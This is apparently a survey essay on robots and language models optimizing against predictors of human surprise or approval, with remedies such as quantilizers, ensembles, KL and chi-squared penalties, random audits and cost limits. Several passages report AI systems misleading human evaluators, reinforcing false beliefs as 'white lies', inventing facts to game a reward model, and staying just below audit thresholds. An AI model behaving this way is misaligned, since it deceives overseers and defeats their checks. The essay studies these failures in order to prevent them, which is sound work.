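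There is little direct evidence about how people's surprise fades over many encounters with a robot. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, cite a hypothesis that odd behavior surprises people less after the first time. They suggest that people form a new theory of the robot that accounts for what they saw. If so, people may notice a harmful habit without being surprised by it, which is a problem for the premise that whatever people notice as wrong surprises them.

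### False beliefs and necessary surprises

An observer who can see the whole situation may still expect the wrong action because of a false belief. Suppose a dog's owner believes that chocolate is harmless to dogs and expects the household robot to give the dog some leftover chocolate cake. The robot has correct information about chocolate's toxicity, but throwing the cake away would surprise the owner, while feeding it to the dog would not.

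The framework that Sreedharan and colleagues propose can be used to calculate the difference. The observer has one or more theories of the robot, plus a fallback hypothesis that none of them is right, under which every behavior is equally likely. A plan's explicability is one minus the probability the observer gives the fallback after seeing the plan. Suppose the owner initially gives the fallback a probability of 5%, and the robot has ten possible behaviors. On the owner's usual theory, the robot feeds the cake to the dog 90% of the time and throws it away 1% of the time. Feeding the cake to the dog then has an explicability of 0.99, and throwing it away has an explicability of 0.66.

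In the tower study described earlier, conforming to a false belief required only some extra lifting. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) describes a case closer to the dog's. Participants monitored a taxi that had to collect four guests, and guests who were farther away paid double. The researchers told participants that it was early morning, which suggested light traffic, but traffic was heavy. The plan that best fit expectations collected the four distant guests and had a payoff of −2.4, compared with 5.2 for the most efficient plan. The 20 people who watched it went on believing that traffic was light, so they missed the reason for the loss.

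Kulkarni and colleagues say their work could be extended to a robot that deceives people by "conforming to or reinforcing wrong human expectations". Sreedharan and colleagues argue that ordinary explicable planning can already count as deception. Such planning is useful mainly when the robot's real model differs from what the person believes, and a plan that fits the person's belief then reinforces the error. They compare these plans to white lies, since the aim is to make the interaction easier. In a milder version, which they call a lie by omission, the robot considers only plans that are optimal by its own standards and picks the one that best fits what the person expects.

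The last thought experiment reverses the problem, because the right plan is the surprising one. A van is backing toward a child, the driver can't hear the delivery robot's horn, and the robot can save the child only by driving under a wheel. If bystanders gave that move a probability of 0.001 and sounding the horn 0.98, the move's residual information is 6.9 nats. With a weight of 10 per nat, the planner adds 69 to the cost of the rescue, on top of the cost of the wrecked robot. It will sound the horn unless its cost function assigns the child's injury a higher cost than these two combined.

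This case is consistent with the argument, which is only that unsurprising plans are acceptable, but it shows a problem with making low surprise an objective. A designer who thought of the van could include the child in the cost function. But people add a surprise term largely because they can't list everything that matters, and in an emergency that nobody listed, the term favors the conventional response. A filter that rejects surprising plans would rule out the rescue completely.

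Schimpf and Fluri argue in an Alignment Forum essay that methods that penalize a robot's side effects have a similar weakness. They argue that none of the three methods they examined can distinguish good high-impact actions from bad ones, so the methods block both unless the reward function explicitly encourages the action. They had run no experiments, and they were writing about impact, not surprise. Surprise can also be useful. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that a robot could behave inexplicably on purpose to draw attention to an event.

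### When approval rises and correctness does not

Experiments have shown that optimization can mislead people, though these experiments measured people's approval or judgments of correctness, and none involved a surprise predictor. In a well-known early example from research on human comparisons by Christiano and colleagues, OpenAI reported in 2017 that a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object had learned to hover between the object and the camera. The people comparing clips mistook this for grasping, and the reward model learned what they approved of. This is an anecdote, reported without error rates.

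Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one task, a language model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. In the other, the model wrote a program, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The researchers compared people's verdicts before and after the model's training, using two different reward models for the question task. The last column covers only cases in which the model was wrong both before and after training.

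| Task and reward | Approval, change in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The evaluators spent slightly more time on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not getting careless.

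The programming reward is the closest thing here to a perfect predictor. It checked whether a program passed the problem's two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people rely on a few simple tests. Its correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts and 0.49 between actual correctness and the verdicts. The reward therefore predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person could, but training on it still made people's verdicts less accurate. After training, incorrect programs often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote, and they were harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the evaluator accepted it, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% and failed the evaluator's first test.

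The question-answering results have a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage. The language model received only the start of it, which in 86% to 88% of cases was too little to determine the answer, so it could learn to be more persuasive but had almost no way to become more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passage, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

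The critics also tried the newer setup with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't explain the whole original pattern. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain on the other two rewards. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that effect. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes Wen and colleagues' reply that they withheld the passage deliberately because real people lack the time to check long articles.

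After this exchange, the 2024 study is weak evidence that well-run training misleads people, but better evidence about what happens when a critic can't check what matters. A surprise predictor is such a critic whenever the observer can't see the harm. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026), a more recent study of legal questions, shows a language model exploiting a crude critic, but it involved no human judgments. Sahoo and Shenk trained the model with a hand-built reward based on the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer. Answers grew from 107 to 193 words on average and contained more citations and legal terms, while accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Nearly all of the drop came from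 missing verdicts. The model was supposed to give its verdict on the last line, and the longer texts usually hit the length limit first. It gave a verdict on only about 35 questions and got about 23 of them right. A person who asked a yes-or-no question would presumably notice that the verdict was missing, so the study is little evidence about whether people can be fooled.

### Explaining the plan

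If the person's expectation is false, the robot can correct it. In *model reconciliation*, an explanation is a set of changes to the person's model of the robot and its surroundings. The robot keeps its own best plan and looks for the smallest set of changes that makes this plan the best one in the person's model too. The dog's owner would learn that chocolate is poisonous to dogs, and throwing the cake away would then make sense to them.

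Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested this with 27 people who supervised a simulated rescue robot using an outdated map. They saw a plan for each of 12 maps and had to decide whether it was the best possible plan or merely one that worked. They could ask for an explanation, which consisted of corrections to the map, and those who did mostly reached the right verdict. Explaining was also much cheaper for the robot than conforming:

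| Plan | Average cost | Average number of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's best plan | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| Plan that fits the old map | 16 | none |

Every plan in the study was workable, although the researchers had warned participants that some might not be. The study therefore didn't test whether explanations help people reject a bad plan. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, which would be a drawback if the next plan were harmful.

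Explanations of this kind also don't help with hidden harm. The robot explains a plan only when it looks odd, and breaking the vase and hiding the pieces looks normal. Even when the robot does explain a plan, the smallest sufficient explanation can leave out the harm. Suppose the person in the dark room doesn't know that the freezer is on the same circuit. To justify throwing the main breaker, the robot only needs to report that the blinds are jammed and the light switch is stuck. Both reports may be true, but the person still doesn't learn that the freezer will thaw. In the van example, there is no time to explain anything.

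### Planning for changing beliefs

People also revise their expectations as they watch. *Active explicability*, the approach that Hanni and Zhang tested with the taxi, predicts these revisions and scores each action against what the person will expect when it happens. In their introductory example, a heat-sensitive robot retrieves valuables from a burning building. If it first avoids a long corridor near the fire, the person infers that it is sensitive to heat, and a later detour around the fire no longer looks strange.

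In the taxi study, the active plan collected one distant guest and then three nearby ones. People who watched it correctly inferred that traffic was heavy. The explicability scores below come from Hanni and Zhang's model of the observer, not from participants' ratings.

| Plan | Payoff | Explicability | Belief about traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient | 5.2 | 0.123 | Mixed |
| Fits initial expectations | −2.4 | 0.161 | Light (wrong) |
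| Active | 4.2 | 0.143 | Heavy (right) |

The plan that kept people misinformed still has the highest explicability score, even though the score allows for changing beliefs. If the planner adds γ times the payoff to that score, it chooses the misleading plan when γ is below about 0.003, the active plan when γ is between about 0.003 and 0.02, and the most efficient plan above that. The objective does not reward true beliefs, so the planner in this study chose the active plan, which revealed the truth, only because it happened to have a higher payoff than the misleading one.

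A planner that predicts how people's beliefs change can also influence those beliefs, by choosing early actions that make later ones look normal. The warehouse robot got from 100 cm to 50 cm this way. Active explicability corrects the assumption that expectations stay fixed, but it also makes this kind of slow approach easier to plan.

### Counting false beliefs as side effects

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) proposes treating changes to people's beliefs as damage that a robot may cause because nobody told it not to, like breaking a vase. The change may be a false belief, lost knowledge, or even a true belief that leads someone to do something harmful. A robot can make a belief false without communicating anything, for example by secretly moving the plates from where a person thinks they are.

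Their method gives the robot an extra reward when it finishes, based on how well the person is likely to do afterwards. The extra term is proportional to the expected value of

$$V(h, s)$$

where *h* is everything the person has observed and *s* is the true state of the world. The person decides what to do on the basis of *h*, but what happens to them depends on *s*. A false belief lowers the value when it leads the person to act badly in the real state.

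In one of the simulated kitchens, the floor is wet. The person can't see this but can see a warning sign, and the robot's shortest route knocks the sign over. A robot with the ordinary reward takes that route, and so does one that considers the person's welfare but assumes that the person can see everything. In both cases, the person slips and loses 10 points. With the new reward, the robot goes around the sign and loses 2 points. In another kitchen, the robot gives up 4 points to put utensils and dishes back where the person expects them.

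Klassen and colleagues' method catches some of the harm that a surprise score misses, because it depends on what happens to the person rather than on how things look. But it penalizes a false belief only if the belief makes the person worse off by the robot's measure. If the owner never misses the vase, the robot isn't penalized for hiding the pieces. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no direct penalty for false beliefs, and note that people consider some acceptable, such as a child's belief in the tooth fairy.

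The method can also favor keeping people ignorant. In a third kitchen, a person who saw the expired food in an open cupboard would eat it without realizing it had expired, so the robot closes the cupboard. The person stays healthy, but would also have stayed healthy, and been better informed, if they had learned that the food had expired. The researchers also wrote the person's possible strategies by hand. A real robot would have to learn them, which would introduce new prediction errors.

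### Asking what an informed observer would think

The broadest reply is that the model could predict the reaction of an observer who knows everything the robot knows and can review the whole period at once, rather than that of the owner who comes home to a tidy room. This observer would see the broken vase and compare the hundredth day in the warehouse with the first. They would also know that chocolate is poisonous to dogs and understand why the robot drove under the van.

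Chandna and colleagues' experiment somewhat supports this approach. Training raised accuracy to 72% when both the reward model and the language model had the full passage, but accuracy stayed near chance when the passages were shortened and the setup was otherwise the same. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of giving the full passage to the reward model from the effect of giving it to the language model.

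An observer who knows the robot's objective and all its options can predict that it will break the vase and hide the pieces, so they won't be surprised when it does. The more an observer knows about a badly designed robot, the less its bad behavior surprises them. To catch such behavior, the model would have to predict whether the informed observer *approves* of it, which would make it a reward model with better-informed judges rather than a surprise predictor.

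Labels for such a model are also hard to get. Nobody has full information, so researchers would have to show people more of what happened and hope that they have the time and expertise to use it. The programming evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study could read and run each program in full, and they still accepted nearly half of the incorrect programs the model wrote after training. The observer also knows only what the robot knows, so if the robot has no record of what else is on the circuit, even this observer has no reason to object when the robot throws the main breaker.

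## Ways to limit the damage

Designers can limit the harm from a surprise predictor's errors by making the planner search less hard, making the score more conservative, collecting new judgments of the planner's current plans, or limiting what the robot may give up to look sensible. Most tests of these remedies used language models or simulated robots, and other models or a simulator usually evaluated the results.

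### Searching less hard

A KL penalty keeps the planner close to its starting behavior, where the critic is usually more accurate. Kwa and colleagues proved that this works if the critic's errors are light-tailed and independent of the target. In that case, the best policy's average target value grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided the target has no upper limit. But they doubt that real errors are independent, and conclude that KL penalties alone can't explain why training on flawed reward models works as well as it does.

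In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against learned reward models and measured true quality as the average score of two larger reward models. Quality ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), but at most 0.007 below with penalties 10 and 50 times as strong. These were single runs, but the results are consistent with the idea that a KL penalty makes quality level off instead of declining.

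A KL limit penalizes good and bad plans equally if they are equally unusual, so it can't steer the robot toward the lights if the predictor gives the breaker a better score.

Early stopping means ending the search or training when real quality peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this point the hacking threshold and lists four shapes the quality curve can take. Quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Early stopping is useful when quality rises and then falls, but if it falls and then rises, a designer who stops at the first decline misses the later improvement. Designers can find out which curve applies by testing at several levels of search, as described earlier.

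A planner can also consider many candidates without always choosing the one with the highest score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated robot tasks, such as placing an apple on a plate without touching obstacles. At each decision, the robot's policy proposed up to 75 short action sequences, and a simulator with deliberately introduced errors, rather than a learned model, scored them for safety and progress. The researchers compared picking the top-scoring sequence with picking one at random, with probability proportional to e^(β × score/σ), where σ is the typical spread of the scores. The table shows the results with 75 candidates.

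| Error in the simulator | Safe completion: top score | Safe completion: softer choice | Violations: top score | Violations: softer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8% of attempts safely and violated a safety constraint in 10.3%. Softer choice therefore helped somewhat. However, the researchers tried four values of β, and the table uses a different one for each kind of error, so it probably overstates what a designer would gain by fixing β in advance.

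### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, a form of weak search with a provable limit on harm (summarized in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those people would carry out, sorts them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.1, for example, a robot could sample 1,000 ordinary plans and choose randomly among the 100 with the highest scores.

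A quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was among ordinary plans. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of ordinary behavior, provided harm is never counted as negative. This bound holds however wrong the score is, and it covers harms nobody has thought of.

We can apply this to the earlier predictor that scored one plan in a thousand, the breaker plans, at 5 instead of −5.

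| Method | Chance of a breaker plan | Average target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plan picked at random | 0.1% | about 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 1.69 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 1.93 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | 100% | −5.00 |
| Best-of-10 | 1% | 1.47 |
| Best-of-1000 | 63% | −1.97 |

With *q* = 0.1, the breaker plans make up 1% of the top tenth, so the robot picks one of them 1% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-1000. Best-of-10 is about as safe as the quantilizer but scores lower on the target on average. Taylor proved that no other method that multiplies each plan's probability by at most 1/*q* achieves a higher expected score than the quantilizer.

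The right *q* depends on how common the overrated plans are. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs, which a generator produces 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. People would find them acceptable 90%, 60% and 40% of the time, respectively, but the rarest has the highest score. A random output is acceptable 74% of the time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks the rare output 20% of the time, and its choices are acceptable 80% of the time. With *q* = 0.5, they are acceptable 88% of the time. Best-of-1000 nearly always picks the rare output, so its choices are acceptable only 40% of the time.

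*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, treats choosing the distribution of ordinary plans as the main difficulty. A random plan from that distribution has to be safe, and a random plan from its top 1% has to accomplish the task. If most owners give their dogs chocolate, a quantilizer built on their behavior will too.

The risk also grows with the number of decisions. If a robot has a 1% chance of choosing a breaker plan at each decision, it has a 63% chance of choosing at least one in 100 decisions, compared with about 10% for ordinary behavior. If a harm requires three rare choices in a row, quantilizing each choice separately can make it 1,000 times as likely as under ordinary behavior. MIRI mentions repeated games as a known weakness of quantilizing.

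The essay *when to use quantilization* points out that the guarantee also assumes that hidden effects are mostly bad. If some ordinary plans do much good that the score omits, a quantilizer may discard them, and only imitating ordinary behavior has a guarantee. If the hidden harm of any plan has a known limit, maximizing the score may be better.

### Asking a person

Designers can also keep the predictor out of the search. The planner picks the lowest-cost plan, and the predictor scores only that plan. If the score falls below a threshold, the robot asks its owner before acting. With a threshold of 0.92, the room-darkening robot asks before breaking the bulbs. If the owner says no, it asks about the main breaker, and if the owner says no again, it switches off the lights. With a threshold of 0.5, it still asks about the bulbs, but if the owner says no, it throws the breaker without asking.

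This arrangement avoids much of the selection for error, because the planner doesn't compare plans by their predicted plausibility. The advantage disappears if the planner treats a question as a penalty and searches for a plan that avoids it. In a discussion of Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an article about AI systems that carry out limited orders, one participant expects a classifier to catch most instructions that people would strongly object to. The participant concedes that the classifier may fail if something optimizes the plans to get past it.

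Replanning after each refusal also makes it more likely that a bad plan will pass. If each bad plan has a 5% chance of passing by mistake, independently of the others, and the planner tries 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The owner has to understand what they are approving. An owner who doesn't know that the freezer is on the same circuit may approve switching off the breaker.

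Besides requesting information when a score is low, a system could do so when more than one explanation fits its data. Taylor and colleagues retell a story about a network that was supposed to distinguish American tanks from Soviet ones. All the pictures of Soviet tanks came from sunny days and all those of American tanks from cloudy days, so the network learned to detect brightness. A better system would have recognized that brightness and tank type explained the pictures equally well, and requested a picture of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day.

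For the robot, the rules "flipping switches is fine" and "flipping light switches is fine" might both fit the training data. They give different answers for the main breaker, so a system that considers both would ask even though the average score is high. This works only if the system's candidate rules include one that distinguishes the two kinds of switch. Taylor and colleagues describe finding the right variables as the hard part.

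### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

An *ensemble* scores each plan with several critics. The planner can use their average, the lowest of their scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If each of *k* critics has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

In the earlier example with normal errors, the plan chosen from 1,000 had an average target value of 2.29, compared with 3.24 for a planner that could measure the target directly. Averaging five predictors with independent errors would raise the 2.29 to 2.96. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, averaging five predictors would raise it only to 2.39, and adding more could not raise it above 2.42.

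Ensembles were an early remedy for overoptimization in language models. Coste and colleagues reported in 2024 that ensembles help, and Eisenstein and colleagues wrote that year that they "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Earlier studies that Wang and colleagues cite found that reward models with the same pretraining make correlated errors.

The members of an ensemble are likely to share errors because of how designers build them. Each member starts as a copy of the same pretrained network, which already represents some inputs as similar and others as different. Training on human judgments then changes each copy relatively little, usually with the same data. If the original network represents a main breaker as just another switch, and the labels contain no breakers, all the copies will probably score it as favorably as other switches. A penalty for disagreement then has no effect,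 because the copies agree.

Mixing networks with different pretraining may not be enough to prevent exploitation. Wang and colleagues trained a language model on the lower of the scores from two reward models with different pretraining. AI judges preferred its answers to the starting model's on 61% of prompts, compared with 67% after training on a single reward model. Its answers were also much longer, averaging 728 tokens instead of 424. Neither reward model could check facts, so their disagreement was a poor guide to whether a detail was invented. But the study had only two ensemble runs, and the larger reward models scored the answers from those runs slightly higher, so the evidence against the ensemble is mixed.

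Pessimism can also work with a single critic. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n sampling can get worse once *n* passes a critical value. They proposed an algorithm that limits how much more likely any output can become, using a χ² (chi-squared) penalty. In a simple form, the objective is

$$\text{expected score} - \frac{\beta}{2}\, E_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{ref}(x)}\right]$$

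where π_ref is the starting policy. The optimal policy multiplies each plan's probability by (r − λ)/β if its score *r* is above a cutoff λ, and never picks the others. This multiplier rises in a straight line with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially.

The difference between the two penalties matters for rare plans with extreme scores. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, a planner that uses the rarely wrong predictor picks a breaker plan 75% of the time, and the other plans it picks average 2.0. With a χ² penalty of β = 0.05, it picks a breaker plan 7% of the time, and the others average 2.1. The χ² planner still makes breaker plans 74 times as likely as they were, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether a plan is bad.

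In an experiment by Huang and colleagues on grade-school math problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as *n* increased, while the pessimistic algorithm kept its gains. They also proved that some loss is unavoidable. Let ε² be the critic's average squared error on the starting policy's outputs, and let *C* be the average of π/π_ref under the policy one would like to match. For any algorithm, there are cases where the result falls short of that policy by at least

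$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Suppose the ideal policy always picks a plan that the starting policy produces 1% of the time, so that *C* is 100. If the critic's typical error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall in the worst case is at least 0.25, however much computation is used.

### New labels and adaptive reward models

The remedies so far add nothing to what the critic has learned. A designer can also ask people about the plans that the planner now selects and retrain the critic on their answers. Even a large random sample of plans may contain no breaker plans. If people label ten plans selected by best-of-1000, about six will be breaker plans, and the chance that none are is less than 1 in 10,000.

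The retrained predictor may have other errors, which the next search will find, so designers have to repeat the process. Wolf and colleagues found in 2025 that repeated retraining reduces overoptimization in language models, but that each round helps less than the last. It is also safer to collect these labels before the robot carries out the plans.

Because repeated labeling is expensive, some researchers try to keep the reward model up to date without it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called R2M, whose reward model also takes in the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally while producing an answer. After each training step, R2M trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each question over the lowest-scoring one. This adds little computation because R2M updates only a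 small part of the network.

R2M raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 points on a benchmark of general questions and by 6.3 points on summaries. But its new training pairs come from the reward model's own ranking. If a surprise predictor trained this way ranked the main breaker first, the update would reinforce that ranking. R2M can adapt to changes in the policy's behavior, but it gets no new evidence about what people think of that behavior.

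### Random audits

An audit checks only some of the behavior against a better judge. The rent-seeking study by Wang and colleagues is the most detailed test of audits in this literature. They used small models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Two larger reward models decided which answer in each pair was better, and the researchers trained proxy reward models on these labels. They then trained Qwen and Llama policies against Qwen and Llama proxies for 600 steps.

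Borrowing a term from economics, they call the part of the proxy score that true quality does not match *rent*. All scores are in standard deviations. The *capture index* is the share of the proxy gain that consists of rent:

$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in quality}}{\text{gain in proxy score}}$$

Without audits, it ended between 0.41 and 0.66. At a fixed level of best-of-n selection, it fell from 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons to 0.17 for those trained on 80,000. This fits the earlier result that the amount of comparison data limits the gain.

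Neither proxy could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and the policies learned to produce whatever their proxy overrated. The Qwen proxy gave high scores to confident details. In 97% to 100% of tests, policies trained against it invented facts about laws, novels and towns that don't exist. The Llama proxy gave high scores to answers that looked diligent, such as advice on where to find the information. Policies trained against it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%.

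The researchers tested audits on the Qwen policy with the Qwen proxy. They audited each answer with probability *p*. An answer that escaped the audit received its proxy score, and an audited one received

$$\text{quality} - F \cdot \max(0,\ \text{rent} - \tau)$$

where *F* sets the size of the fine and τ is a tolerance that 90% of the starting models' answers met. To separate frequency from severity, they kept *p* × *F* at 1. An answer whose rent exceeded the tolerance by one standard deviation thus faced a 2% chance of a fine of 50, a 5% chance of a fine of 20, or a 20% chance of a fine of 5. The win rate in the table is the share of prompts on which two AI judges, on average, preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

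| Training | Answers audited | Win rate | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Random audits, F = 50 | 2% | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Random audits, F = 20 | 5% | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Random audits, F = 5 | 20% | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Random audits, no fine | 5% | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Targeted audits, F = 20 | 8.2% | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Quality score for every answer | 100% | 75.7% | −0.26 |

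With the expected fine held constant, the win rate rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in the frequency of fines (confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the improvement came as the frequency rose from 2% to 5%. Rare, large fines halved the capture index, but the judges noticed little improvement in the answers. Such fines probably work poorly because a few fined answers dominate the training updates.

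With 5% of answers audited, adding a fine raised the win rate from 68.0% to 70.9%. The researchers take this as a sign that the fines, rather than the extra information about quality, caused most of the improvement. They made this comparison only at 5%, so the extra information may explain more of the improvement at 20%.

In the targeted version, the researchers audited an answer whenever the Qwen proxy scored it well above the Llama proxy. They set the threshold to catch 5% of the starting models' answers, but the share audited rose to 8.2% as the policy changed. Targeted audits had the highest win rate of the partial audits, but random audits at 5% gained about as much per audit.

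A policy can learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, as taxpayers sometimes do. With a fixed threshold, 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below it, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 points, so this is only weak evidence of evasion.

Random audits with moderate fines therefore seem a sensible default, but the study covers only small models, and no people judged the answers. Human audits would also take a lot of work. Each run produced 307,200 answers, so auditing 5% of them would take 256 hours at one minute per answer. For a surprise predictor, the auditors would also need to see more than the ordinary observer does, or they would approve the tidy room with the hidden vase.

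### Limits on real cost

A designer can refuse to let the robot trade away more than a certain amount of real performance for the sake of looking sensible. In *Safe Explicable Planning*, Hanni and colleagues use two models, the robot's own and the one that a person has of the robot. The robot looks for the policy that does best in the person's model, subject to

$$V_{robot}^{\pi}(s) \ge \delta\, V_{robot}^{*}(s)$$

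in every state *s*. The left side is the policy's expected return in the robot's own model, the right side contains the best possible return, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets.

The example of the dog's owner shows how this constraint differs from a weighted objective. Suppose throwing away the chocolate cake has a return of 10 and feeding it to the dog, for whom it is poisonous, has a return of −100. With δ = 0.9, every permitted plan must return at least 9, so the robot can't feed the cake to the dog, however strongly the owner expects it to. With a weighted sum, a large enough weight on expectations would make the robot feed the cake to the dog.

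In a test with a physical robot, a person expected the robot to put a napkin beside her plate, not knowing that a vase of water restricted its arm's movement. The lowest-cost plan put the napkin next to the vase, far from her. With δ = 0.85, the robot drove around to her side and put the napkin by the plate. With δ = 0.80, it had enough leeway to move the vase aside first. Both plans met her expectations without the risk of knocking the vase over.

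Choosing δ takes some knowledge of the task. In a simulated world where the robot walks along a cliff, the best return is 94 and the longest safe detour has a return of 90, so Hanni and colleagues suggest setting δ to 90/94, or about 0.957. The rule as written also requires positive returns. If the best return is −10, δ = 0.9 requires a return of at least −9, which no plan can reach, so a designer working with negative returns would need a fixed allowance below the best return instead.

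Computation is another limit. Even a grid of 20 squares has about four billion policies, and with δ = 0.90, finding all the best permitted ones took about 90 minutes. A greedy method that finds only one of them took about a second. The experiments compare behavior and computing time, but not people's reactions.

The guarantee depends on how accurate and complete the robot's own model is. In the room-darkening example, the robot's cost function leaves out the freezer, so a limit on cost wouldn't rule out using the breaker. Searching through more candidate actions also makes errors in the robot's model more dangerous. Khattar and colleagues tested a rule that considered only actions the faulty simulator predicted to be safe, then picked the one that made the most progress. With noisy object positions, the rule chose unsafe actions in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75 candidates.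 Some of the increase may have come from the robot finding a permitted action more often, but all these unsafe actions had passed the safety check.

### Three kinds of failure

The remedies differ most in how they handle random errors, systematic errors such as overrating every breaker, and observers who are wrong themselves.

| Remedy | Random error | Systematic error | Wrong observer |
|---|---|---|---|
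| KL limit or early stopping | Less selection for error, but also less gain | Delays exploitation | Helps only if ordinary behavior is safe |
| Quantilizer | Same | At most 1/*q* times the ordinary harm | Same limit, if ordinary plans rarely do the harm |
| Asking a person | Catches some bad plans, with needless questions | Misses plans that score well | The person may approve the harm |
| Ensemble | Averages out independent errors | Helps only if the members differ | No help |
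| χ² penalty | Less weight on extreme scores | Limits how often it can matter | Helps only if ordinary behavior is safe |
| New labels or audits | Corrects the score gradually | Finds errors that search exploits | Helps only if the judges know more |
| Limit on real cost | Limits the cost of a mistake | Same, for harm in the robot's model | Same, even if people expect the harm |

Explaining the plan, discussed earlier, can also help with a wrong observer if the robot knows what the person is missing.

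Designers can combine these methods, but milder search makes errors harder to find by labeling selected plans. With q = 0.1, only one selected plan in a hundred is a breaker plan, so people would need to label about 300 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing one. With best-of-1000, they would need to label only three. A designer could therefore run the heavy search in simulation, have people label the plans it selects, and let the real robot act only on plans from the milder search.
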